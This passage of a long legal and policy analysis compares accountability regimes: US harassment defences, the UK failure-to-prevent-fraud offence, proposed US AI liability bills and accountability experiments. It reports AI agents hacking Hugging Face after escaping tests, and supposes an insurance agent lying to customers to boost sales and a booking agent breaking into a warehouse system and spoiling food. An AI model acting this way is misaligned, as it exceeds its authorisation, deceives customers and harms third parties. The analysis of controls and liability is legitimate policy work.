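Whether a defence like this keeps employers careful depends on how closely judges examine the procedures. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 opinions from federal employment discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to examine who won, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

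The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database, leaving out the Supreme Court. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of "structure", such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. A judge "deferred" to a structure by treating it as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. The students did not count it as deference if the judge examined the structure even briefly, so the results probably understate how often judges deferred.

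Krieger and colleagues cite the example of *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which an employee sued over harassment by her supervisor and the employer pointed to its complaints procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but ruled for the employer without a trial, observing that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do".

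Some judges were harder to satisfy. In a 1986 case, Mississippi Power & Light said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court examined the rule and decided in her favour. It found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway.

Deference became more common over time. Edelman and colleagues found that trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, they found no deference before 1980, but a rate of almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Deference was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. The second condition is worrying for AI, since a judge can't easily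 observe why an agent acted as it did and may rely on a certificate instead.

Employees were also more likely to lose when judges deferred to an employer's structures without examining them. On the study's figures, an employee who would otherwise have an even chance of winning at least part of her case has about a 25% chance if the judge defers to a structure, and about a 23% chance if the judge examines it and finds it adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as one a judge had examined and approved. Judges also deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

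### Did deference decide the cases?

A judge may have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy only to support the result. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't rule this out, but two findings make them doubt that it explains everything. The link between deference to the employer's policy and defeat for the employee was just as strong after they allowed for judges' politics, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. The link also held in 450 rulings on whether employers could win intentional discrimination claims without a trial, where judges must draw every inference in the employee's favour.

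Krieger and colleagues suspect that judges who think of discrimination as something badly run companies do will see formal procedures as a sign that a company is well run, perhaps without noticing that this is an inference.

Other explanations are less troubling. Some employees' lawyers may never have challenged the policy, leaving the judge little to examine. Most discrimination complaints end before any judge writes an opinion. If employers with obviously bad procedures tend to settle, the remaining cases will involve better procedures, and judges will do less damage by trusting them. Krieger and colleagues point out that selection could also work the other way, because lawyers may turn away employees who never used the complaints procedure. The weakest victims of a bad procedure would then be missing from the data.

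A more serious limit is that the sample ends about 18 months after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*. Only 15% of the opinions involved a hostile environment, and judges deferred even more often in cases about intentional discrimination, which the 1998 defence doesn't cover. The studies therefore show that judges already had a habit of deferring when the Supreme Court created the defence, and can't show that the defence caused it.

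A later study by Sherwyn, a law professor at Cornell, and two co-authors found that courts often depart from the defence's two-part test, according to a summary by Hotel Online. If a court drops the part about the employee's conduct, an employer can win on its procedures alone, even against an employee who complained immediately.

### What the procedures did in 805 workplaces

Accepting the existence of a procedure as a defence would matter less if the usual procedures worked. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, tested whether they do, using data from 805 American private employers between 1971 and 2002. They asked each employer when it had introduced its programmes and matched the answers to a yearly federal census of its workforce.

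The researchers measured the share of managers who were women, reasoning that harassment drives women out of their jobs, so a programme that reduces it should help a company keep them. They did not count incidents of harassment because good training teaches people to recognise it, so complaints may rise even as behaviour improves. They compared the share of women managers in each workplace before and after a programme began, allowing for other personnel policies and changes in the local workforce.

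| Programme | Workplaces with it by 2002 | What followed its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | 98% | Fewer Asian-American women managers overall, and fewer black and Hispanic women managers where women managers were scarcest |
| Training for managers | 82% | More white, black and Asian-American women managers |
| Training for all employees | 64% | Fewer white women managers |

Training managers raised white women's share of management jobs by an estimated 16% in workplaces where women held under 6.7% of those jobs. Where women held more than 37.5%, it raised the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women by 14% to 16% each. These are relative changes, some from a low base. Black women made up only 1.8% of managers in the average workplace in 2002.

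Dobbin and Kalev think the difference lies in how the training treats people. Managers learned to spot trouble and step in as allies of the victim. Other employees mostly got a list of forbidden acts, which cast men as suspects. In earlier experiments, such training made the men most inclined to harass score worse afterwards. Women rarely used grievance procedures, and in one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who complained had faced retaliation. Neither kind of training improved the results of these procedures.

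The share of women managers is an indirect measure that other things also affect. A company might train its managers because it had decided to promote more women, and the effect of that decision would then be attributed to the training. The researchers tried to check this by looking at diversity training, which should signal the same commitment, and found that it did not have the same effect. That helps, but it doesn't rule out cases where a company introduces a grievance procedure after a scandal and then loses women because of the scandal. The data also stop before online training became common. They are fairly good evidence that what followed the popular programmes differed greatly from one programme to another, but weaker evidence of how much harassment any of them prevented.

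The difference between programmes matters for a legal defence, because a court that accepted a grievance procedure and a training course as reasonable care, without asking what either achieved, would give employers as much credit for the programmes that seemed to backfire as for the one that seemed to help.

Dobbin and Kelly (2007), in *How to Stop Harassment*, found that personnel experts promoted these measures, which judges and legislators had not designed, and that most employers had them by the late 1990s. By 1998, 95% of companies had a grievance procedure, so having one did little to distinguish careful employers from careless ones. The 1998 decisions may still have affected how employers developed their systems. *The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights* (Stanford Law Review, 2026) links those decisions to the growth of a "sexual harassment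 bureaucracy" inside companies.

### The UK's failure-to-prevent offences

British prosecutors used to struggle to convict large companies of economic crimes because they generally had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", in practice somebody very senior, had taken part. The Bribery Act 2010 was the first UK law to get around this by making it an offence in itself to fail to prevent a crime, according to JD Supra. Two offences of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion followed in 2017.

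The newest offence, failing to prevent fraud, is in the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. It took effect on 1 September 2025, according to The Law Society's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*. A company is guilty if a person "associated" with it commits one of a list of fraud offences, intending to benefit the company or a client whom that person serves on the company's behalf. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the company. Unlike the bribery offence, this one applies only to large organisations, defined as those that meet two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees.

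The company has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures when the fraud took place, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. The bribery offence has a similar defence for "adequate" procedures. Prosecutors must prove the underlying fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but the company must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities.

The law firm WilmerHale's article *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) calls failure to prevent fraud a strict liability offence. That is right in that a company can be guilty even if nobody senior knew about the fraud. But a company is not guilty if it can prove it took reasonable care to prevent the fraud, so the offence works more like negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

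The 2023 Act defines prevention procedures as procedures "designed to prevent" associated persons from committing fraud. This definition concerns the procedures' purpose. It could not sensibly require them to succeed every time, because a company needs the defence only after they have failed at least once. The word "reasonable" still allows a court to consider how well they had worked before that. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* describes procedures that companies can adopt, but it is only advisory, and a company that follows it may still fail to persuade a court.

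The UK offence would not apply to the refund marketplace, because it covers only fraud committed for a company. The people who sent in fake photographs were outsiders trying to enrich themselves, and the offence does not cover such fraud even if the company's controls failed to stop it.

### What prosecutions and settlements show

The bribery offence has been in force much longer than the fraud offence, but it has produced little guidance on how good procedures must be. Large companies usually settle. In a deferred prosecution agreement, a company accepts a statement of facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors suspend the case with a judge's approval. Rolls-Royce in 2017 and Airbus in 2020 resolved bribery allegations this way. A company that settles does not have to convince a jury that its procedures were adequate, so they go untested in court. The 2023 Act allows the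 same kind of agreement for fraud.

WilmerHale also argues from the bribery cases that settlements may make the offence look easier to prove than it is. A company negotiating a settlement may accept that somebody paid a bribe, but in a contested trial prosecutors would have to prove every element of the bribery to a jury.

The best-known contested case involved Skansen Interiors, a small office-refurbishment firm. New management discovered that a former managing director had paid bribes to win work, and reported this to the police. The firm argued that its general rules on honesty and its checks on payments were adequate for a company of its size, but the jury rejected this argument in 2018. The judge imposed no punishment because the firm was by then dormant and had no assets.

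Skansen had no policy specifically about bribery, and companies have tended to conclude that they need one. Juries don't give reasons, so companies can't learn much more from the verdict. The jurors may have thought that a policy would have stopped the bribes, or only that a firm without one could not have been trying to prevent them. The case does show that the defence can fail, and that a company can't expect to escape conviction because it is small and was honest afterwards.

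### Can an AI agent commit the fraud?

An AI agent is almost certainly not an "associated person" under the 2023 Act. The Act refers to "a person" who is an employee, agent or subsidiary, or who otherwise performs services, and English law does not treat software as a person. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of somebody with authority to act for another.

Even if a court read the word broadly enough to cover an AI agent, the agent would still have to commit fraud. The most relevant offence, fraud by false representation, requires somebody to make a statement dishonestly, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending a gain or a loss. Courts judge dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people, in light of what the defendant knew or believed. They have no settled way to determine what an AI agent believed.

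Prosecutors would look for a human instead. In WilmerHale's example, a listed company uses AI to draft an announcement before its half-year results, and the draft describes a profitable contract that nobody has signed. The finance director knows this but approves the draft because he hopes to lift the share price. He assumes he can blame the software if anybody asks. According to WilmerHale, it would be largely irrelevant that the error came from the AI. Investigators would focus on what the director knew when he approved the statement, and on whether he had instructed the system in a way likely to produce optimistic claims.

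The company's own controls can provide evidence against it here. Training managers in the limits of AI helps a company show that it had reasonable procedures, but also makes it easier to prove that a manager who approved an unchecked statement knew it might be false. Saved prompts can likewise help or hurt the company's case. Its lawyers will notice this risk, but the company shouldn't stop training people because of it.

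The harder case is an agent whose statements nobody approves. Suppose a large British insurer uses an agent to sell home insurance by chat. The agent falsely tells 3,000 customers that a policy covers flooding, because customers who hear this are more likely to buy. If no employee knew, nobody was dishonest, so the insurer has not committed the offence and does not need a defence based on its procedures.

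Now suppose a sales manager reads the complaints, realises what the agent is saying and leaves it running to meet his target. He may well have committed fraud himself, and the insurer would then have to prove that its procedures were reasonable. The customers lose the same amount in both versions. As with directors in Delaware, the legal consequences depend on what somebody knew, and it is less likely that anybody knew if nobody at the company reads the agent's conversations.

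The law firm Trowers & Hamlins warns that a company without human oversight of its AI might fail to show that it had reasonable procedures. This is probably good advice for a company that relies on AI to detect fraud by its staff. For the insurer, the lack of oversight becomes a problem only after prosecutors have identified a person who acted dishonestly. The agent's supplier might be associated with the insurer because it performs services for the insurer, but prosecutors would again need to prove that the supplier or one of its staff had committed fraud. Customers could still sue the insurer under contract or consumer law.

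### Designing a safe harbour for AI controls

The two regimes agree on one important point: the company must prove its defence.

| | US harassment defence | UK fraud offence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers liability | A supervisor's harassment creates a hostile environment | An associated person commits fraud to benefit the company |
| Who proves the harm | The employee, on the balance of probabilities | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt |
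| What the company must prove | Its own reasonable care and the employee's unreasonable failure to avoid harm | Reasonable procedures, or that it was not reasonable to expect any |
| When there is no defence | The supervisor took a tangible action, such as firing the victim | None specified |
| Who gets the money | The employee | The state |

There is a good case for keeping the burden of proof on the company when an AI agent causes harm, because the company usually holds the evidence, as in product liability cases. Keeping the burden on the company also gives it a reason to keep good records.

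Requiring "reasonable" care is not enough to make courts test whether a control works. Neither regime lists controls that guarantee a company protection, but many American judges in effect created such a list by accepting a policy and a complaints procedure without examining them. A safe harbour with a written list would make it even easier for courts to skip that test, because they would only need to check that the AI company had a monitor, a log and a human approval step, much as the judge in *Leopold* checked that there was a policy.

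A rule-maker could instead require companies to show that their controls catch planted errors, like those that could test a bank's overseer. The refund marketplace might have to show that in the previous three months it had mixed 200 claims with fake photographs in with the real ones, and that the agent or the supervisor had stopped at least 190. Such a test would measure how well the control worked before the harm occurred.

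Checking whether procedures work should be easier for AI agents than it was for harassment. Dobbin and Kalev needed 32 years of data and an indirect measure because nobody can stage harassment in a real workplace to see whether the procedures catch it, whereas a company can test an agent with fake claims every week. WilmerHale already advises companies to test their AI controls against realistic failures both when they introduce the controls and regularly afterwards.

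Companies would object that a required success rate is arbitrary. They would also object, reasonably, that small firms can't afford constant testing. Another problem is that a company that chooses its own test cases can choose easy ones, so a high score would mean little unless someone independent set the test. Even so, a court learns more from a mediocre test of whether a control catches anything than from proof that the control exists.

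If a safe harbour for AI adopted the US defence, the part about the victim's own conduct would probably change the most. An employee knows who is harassing her and can usually find out how to complain, but the marketplace's sellers had no fair chance to prevent their loss. If the marketplace had to prove that they had unreasonably failed to protect themselves, it would lose, however good its controls. A safe harbour without this requirement would be far more useful to AI companies, but the sellers would bear the loss whenever a court found the controls adequate.

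### Who answers for the harm

A US employer is accountable to its employee for the outcome when a supervisor harasses her by using the employer's power against her. For other harassment by a supervisor, the employer is accountable for both the outcome and its controls, but it may avoid liability if a judge accepts those controls. A large British company is accountable to the state for its controls once an associated person has committed fraud for its benefit, and the fine does not compensate the victims. When a US judge accepts a complaints procedure without examining it, nobody is accountable for whether it works. Under the UK fraud offence, nobody is accountable for an AI agent's false statements if no person was dishonest.

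## American proposals to make AI companies liable

British prosecutors cannot convict a company of failing to prevent fraud unless they find a dishonest person. American prosecutors face a similar obstacle when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to touch. After the incidents of summer 2026, members of Congress began proposing laws to hold the companies behind such agents liable. Some proposals would make liability depend on whether a company used reasonable safeguards, while others would make a developer pay for the harm however careful it had been. None had become law by early December 2026.

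### Hacking that nobody intended

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates from 1986. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant entered a computer without authorisation, or went beyond what was authorised, and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who breaks into a rival's server easily meets this test. OpenAI's staff learned about the break-in at Hugging Face only afterwards, so it is hard to name anyone at the company who meets it. In early August, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the law when an autonomous agent does the hacking.

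Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the breach would make them "read like a criminal indictment". For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not rely on a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagrees. He thinks that only the first company whose agents carried out such a breach could claim not to have known that they might.

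Kajunju is right that the danger is now well known, but the law requires more specific knowledge. A developer can know that agents sometimes escape from tests without knowing that one of them is entering a particular company's computers. The law punishes some reckless damage, but only when the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. Victims can sue under the law, but they face the same difficulty because they must first show that somebody broke it.

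### When everyone was careful

Victims can also sue under ordinary state law. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to show that the company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers, is more optimistic and argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of what is needed to hold AI companies liable.

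If a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the employer must pay even if it was careful and so not negligent. This is vicarious liability, and it applies because the driver committed a tort, a civil wrong that the victim can sue over. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that software has no legal duties to breach, so an AI agent cannot commit a tort and its owner cannot be vicariously liable. Partly for this reason, the article favours giving agents legal duties of their own.

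Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies liability for AI, has warned that nobody may be liable for some harms when the developer and deployer both took reasonable care, since the law does not treat the agent as a wrongdoer. If a person had done the same thing, the victim would have had somebody to sue.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The victim must still establish a ground for liability, and the company can still argue that it took reasonable care. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, therefore goes too far in describing the law as assigning liability to the company that deployed the agent. AB 316 also doesn't close the gap that worries Weil, because the companies in his example have no need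 to blame the agent.

### The White House and the Federal Trade Commission

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's support for legal liability to cause conflicts over who pays. At the White House on 29 September, executives of leading AI companies signed a commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. It describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

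Although the commitment is a moral promise, a victim might still use it in court as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, and a developer that had adopted every layer might use it to show that it took reasonable care. If judges treated the listed controls as they once treated employers' complaints procedures, the commitment could become an informal safe harbour without a vote in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors' reports would give both sides more evidence.

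The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against unfair practices without a new statute. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test covers the outcome as well as the controls. In September 2026 the FTC's chair said that companies answer for what their agents do. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

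Some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the FTC could fine developers for unauthorised hacks, but it can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. It also has limited power to recover money for victims. An FTC investigation may well lead a company to improve its controls, but a victim who needs compensation will probably have to sue.

### Bills that depend on reasonable care

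Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act has separate tests for developers and for operators, who are roughly the same as deployers. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Without the phrase "had reason to know", a developer could avoid liability by never testing whether its agent could hack.

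Accounts of the test for operators differ. In Mills' version, an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause such damage, which is much harder to prove. Both versions appear to describe the agent as reckless. Courts normally call someone reckless for consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is unclear how they would apply that to software, though written reasoning like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might help them.

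Under the senators' bill, companies would face both criminal charges and civil claims. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, according to 葉, and Murphy has warned that executives could go to prison. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

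Hawley had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, so anyone they harmed could bring a product-liability claim, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The bill lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

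Much of the liability in the bill still depends on whether the developer took care. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as making developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that causes harm. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a design claim can rest on whether a reasonable alternative was available, so a victim might win by identifying a safer design that the developer could have used. The claim for an unreasonably dangerous product may be stricter, because American courts have traditionally judged such products without considering how carefully they were made. The bill also covers emotional distress and serious distortion of a person's behaviour, which reflects its sponsors' concern about chatbots and children.

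According to Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer counts as a developer if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer is in the case and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed and can then try to recover the money from the developer.

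This gives a company a good reason to check that its supplier is solvent before buying an agent, but it could also make a careful company pay for a defect it could neither see nor fix. The bill would bar contracts from waiving victims' rights or unreasonably limiting liability. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, which could help past victims but could not deter conduct that had already happened.

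### Bills that would make careful developers pay

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, published a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Developers would have to pay for harm their agents caused even if they had taken reasonable care. A victim would not have to learn what happened inside the developer's laboratory, but would still have to show that the developer's agent did the damage. That can be difficult too. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it.

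Trahan has also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal regulator for advanced AI but set no binding safety standards. Together, her two bills would leave developers fairly free to choose their controls and make them pay when those controls failed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies much more on accountability for controls, because it would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

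The draft SAFE AI Act combines accountability for controls with accountability for outcomes. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability seems to depend on what the model did, regardless of the developer's precautions. If so, the evaluators' approval would not excuse a developer, but lawmakers could easily add such an exception before the draft becomes a bill.

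The strictest proposal also covers the fewest cases. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for legislators to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make a developer strictly liable if its AI model caused a catastrophe, defined as killing at least 100 people, seriously injuring at least 500, significantly disrupting critical infrastructure, or destroying at least $1 billion of property, in one event or over 12 months. The bill would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of such harm.

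If several such developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them, and the developers would then split the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Deployers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them. The institute argues that negligence is impossible for victims to prove because only a few laboratories hold the evidence.

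It also compares frontier AI to blasting with explosives, for which courts have long imposed strict liability. The comparison is weak because courts decide whether blasting is abnormally dangerous from its usual risks, while the model bill treats AI development as ultra-hazardous only when it causes a catastrophe. The bill in effect bases liability on the outcome rather than the activity.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | What triggers liability | Defences | Harm covered | Status in early December 2026 |
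|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards when they had reason to know the agent could hack; for operators, knowingly running an agent that hacks recklessly | Reasonable safeguards for developers; lack of knowledge for operators | Damage or loss from hacking | Proposed around 1 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Defective design, failure to warn, broken promise or unreasonably dangerous defect | Reasonable care, against some claims | Broad, including emotional distress | Introduced in September 2025 |
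| CLAIM Act | Developers | An agent harms a third party | Reasonable care is no defence | Harm to third parties | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | A model takes an unintended action against a third party | Reasonable care is apparently no defence | Harm to third parties | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | The model causes a catastrophe | Neither care nor the model's autonomy is a defence | Catastrophes only | Model text |

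### Safe harbours

Other lawmakers have tried to reward good controls with protection from lawsuits. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this approach the "carrot". A company gets immunity if it accepts outside audits or publishes information about its systems. His "stick" is ordinary liability, and his "net" is a scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault.

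California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state audit and certify AI models. In its original form, the bill gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. It stalled in the state Senate that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Developers that published specified information about their models would have been immune from some claims when professionals, such as doctors, used the models in serving clients. Reckless developers would have lost the immunity. The bill made no progress after its introduction.

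SB 813 was better designed than a checklist because an outside body would have had to examine the model. But developers would presumably have chosen and paid their certifiers, giving the certifiers a reason to be lenient, like the audit firms described in the accusations against Delve. A certificate issued before release is also weak evidence of what an agent will do after its developer updates it.

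### One break-in under every rule

Suppose an importer uses an AI agent to book unloading slots at warehouses. One night, a cold-storage warehouse has no free slots until Thursday, so the agent breaks into the warehouse's computers and deletes another customer's booking. In doing so it also resets the cooling system, and by morning $2 million of the warehouse company's frozen food has spoiled. The agent's developer had met every recognised standard, an auditor had certified its controls, and its monitor was running all night. The importer had followed the developer's instructions.

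Prosecutors would have no case under the current hacking law, because no person knew about the break-in. The warehouse could sue the developer for negligence but would probably lose, although a court can find that an entire industry's standards are too low. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. AB 316 would make little difference, because the developer's defence would be that it had been careful.

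The AI Agent Accountability Act would probably not help either. The developer's safeguards would count as reasonable unless the court rejected the standards themselves, and the importer did not know that its agent would hack anyone.

The AI LEAD Act is harder to apply. The warehouse might argue that an agent that breaks into computers to book a delivery slot is unreasonably dangerous, however carefully the developer built it. But the sponsors' summary lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who can sue, so a company might have to persuade an attorney general to bring the case. If the developer were bankrupt, the importer could be liable in its place.

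The developer would owe the $2 million under the CLAIM Act. It would probably owe the same under the SAFE AI Act, since nobody intended the agent to break in. The damage falls far short of the $1 billion threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill, so the warehouse would receive nothing under that bill unless the loss counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer's model would have to cause 500 such losses within a year to reach the threshold. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence under SB 813.

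The results differ so much because the developer's controls met the recognised standards but the warehouse still suffered a loss, so accountability for controls and accountability for outcomes lead to almost entirely different answers. If the developer had switched off its monitor to save money, it would face a serious risk of liability under nearly all of the liability proposals except the model bill. When its controls meet the standards, only the CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act clearly give the warehouse a good chance of recovering its loss.

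### Open models, small firms and insurance

Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. These developers can't monitor or switch off the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models because they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Strict liability could have much the same effect as a ban if a developer that earned nothing from a copy had to pay for any harm the copy caused.

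Under the model bill, a developer that released its weights would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years. The foreseeability limit may protect developers less than it appears to, because people remove safeguards so often that a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. Supporters can reply that developers choose whether to release a model nobody can recall, and will think harder about it if they bear the risk. Liability is also harder to enforce against a developer abroad.

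The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits, but this is difficult to enforce when people can freely copy the developer's model file. An American company running a Chinese open model might then be liable in the developer's place.

Small firms worry instead that one large judgment could close a start-up that did nothing careless. The Future of Life Institute's proposal avoids this with a computing-power threshold that exempts nearly everyone except the largest developers. A similar threshold in the CLAIM Act would protect small developers but leave the warehouse without compensation if a small developer's agent spoiled the food. Strict liability can also reduce small firms' legal costs, because a trial about what happened is usually cheaper than one about whether years of engineering decisions were reasonable.

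Insurance could turn an unpredictable judgment into a regular cost, and insurers might demand better controls in return for lower premiums. But insurers set prices from past claims, and agents have a short history. Thousands of businesses may also use the same model, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims in one week. The institute warns that no insurer can absorb the worst failures. This supports its case that the danger is serious but weakens the case that liability can control it, because a developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $50 billion of damage or $500 billion.

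Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes, so that they bear some of the cost of the worst risks while they can still pay. A court would have to estimate how close a minor accident came to disaster, and experts may disagree widely about that.

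Some senators oppose new burdens of any kind. At the September hearing, the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Ohm supported strict liability, though LaCasse reports that he limited it to deaths and serious physical injuries from AI-related hacking. This narrower liability would be easier to insure than liability for every loss, but the owner of the spoiled food would still have to prove negligence.

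### What companies answer for today

American companies can already be liable to victims for harm their agents cause, but usually only if the victim proves carelessness or a defective product. They answer to the FTC and state attorneys general for some of their controls, and have promised the White House that they will adopt others. When an agent harms a stranger even though its developer and deployer both took reasonable care, the law may not require anyone to pay. The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act would make the developer pay for that harm, while the AI Agent Accountability Act would mostly leave the cost with the victim.

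## Experiments on judging people by process or by result

Lawmakers who want AI developers to pay for harm expect liability to make them more careful. Psychologists have tested a related question, whether individuals work better when they must explain how they did a task (process accountability) or when only the result counts (outcome accountability). In most direct comparisons, people did better under process accountability, but in a much longer experiment they did better under outcome accountability.

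### Having to explain a judgment

In an early comparison, published in 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Some participants expected to justify their procedure, while others expected to be evaluated only on their results. Those who expected to justify their procedure took more of the available information into account and were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Judging people on results mainly added random variation to their answers.

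*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis on accountability, notes that the two groups did not differ in how much information they looked up. The advantage therefore probably came from how people used the information.

Using more information can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found in *Accountability* that people who had to answer for their predictions responded more to useful evidence, but also let irrelevant details weaken their conclusions. A loan officer who expects to explain a decision might read the whole file and then give weight to a hobby the applicant mentioned.

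### Simple and complex tasks

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports that the advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. In the first of its three experiments, 131 undergraduates each made 120 predictions about the popularity of mobile phones designed for elderly people, and saw the correct score after each one. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Some students expected an interview about their strategy, while others knew that only their accuracy would count.

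In the simple version of the task, a phone's popularity was 1 + 3a + 2b + c, plus a small random error. Each letter was 1 if the phone had that feature and 0 if not, so a feature always added the same amount. In the complex version, a feature's effect depended on the others. A phone with only the first feature scored about 7, but a phone with all three scored about 1, the same as a phone with none.

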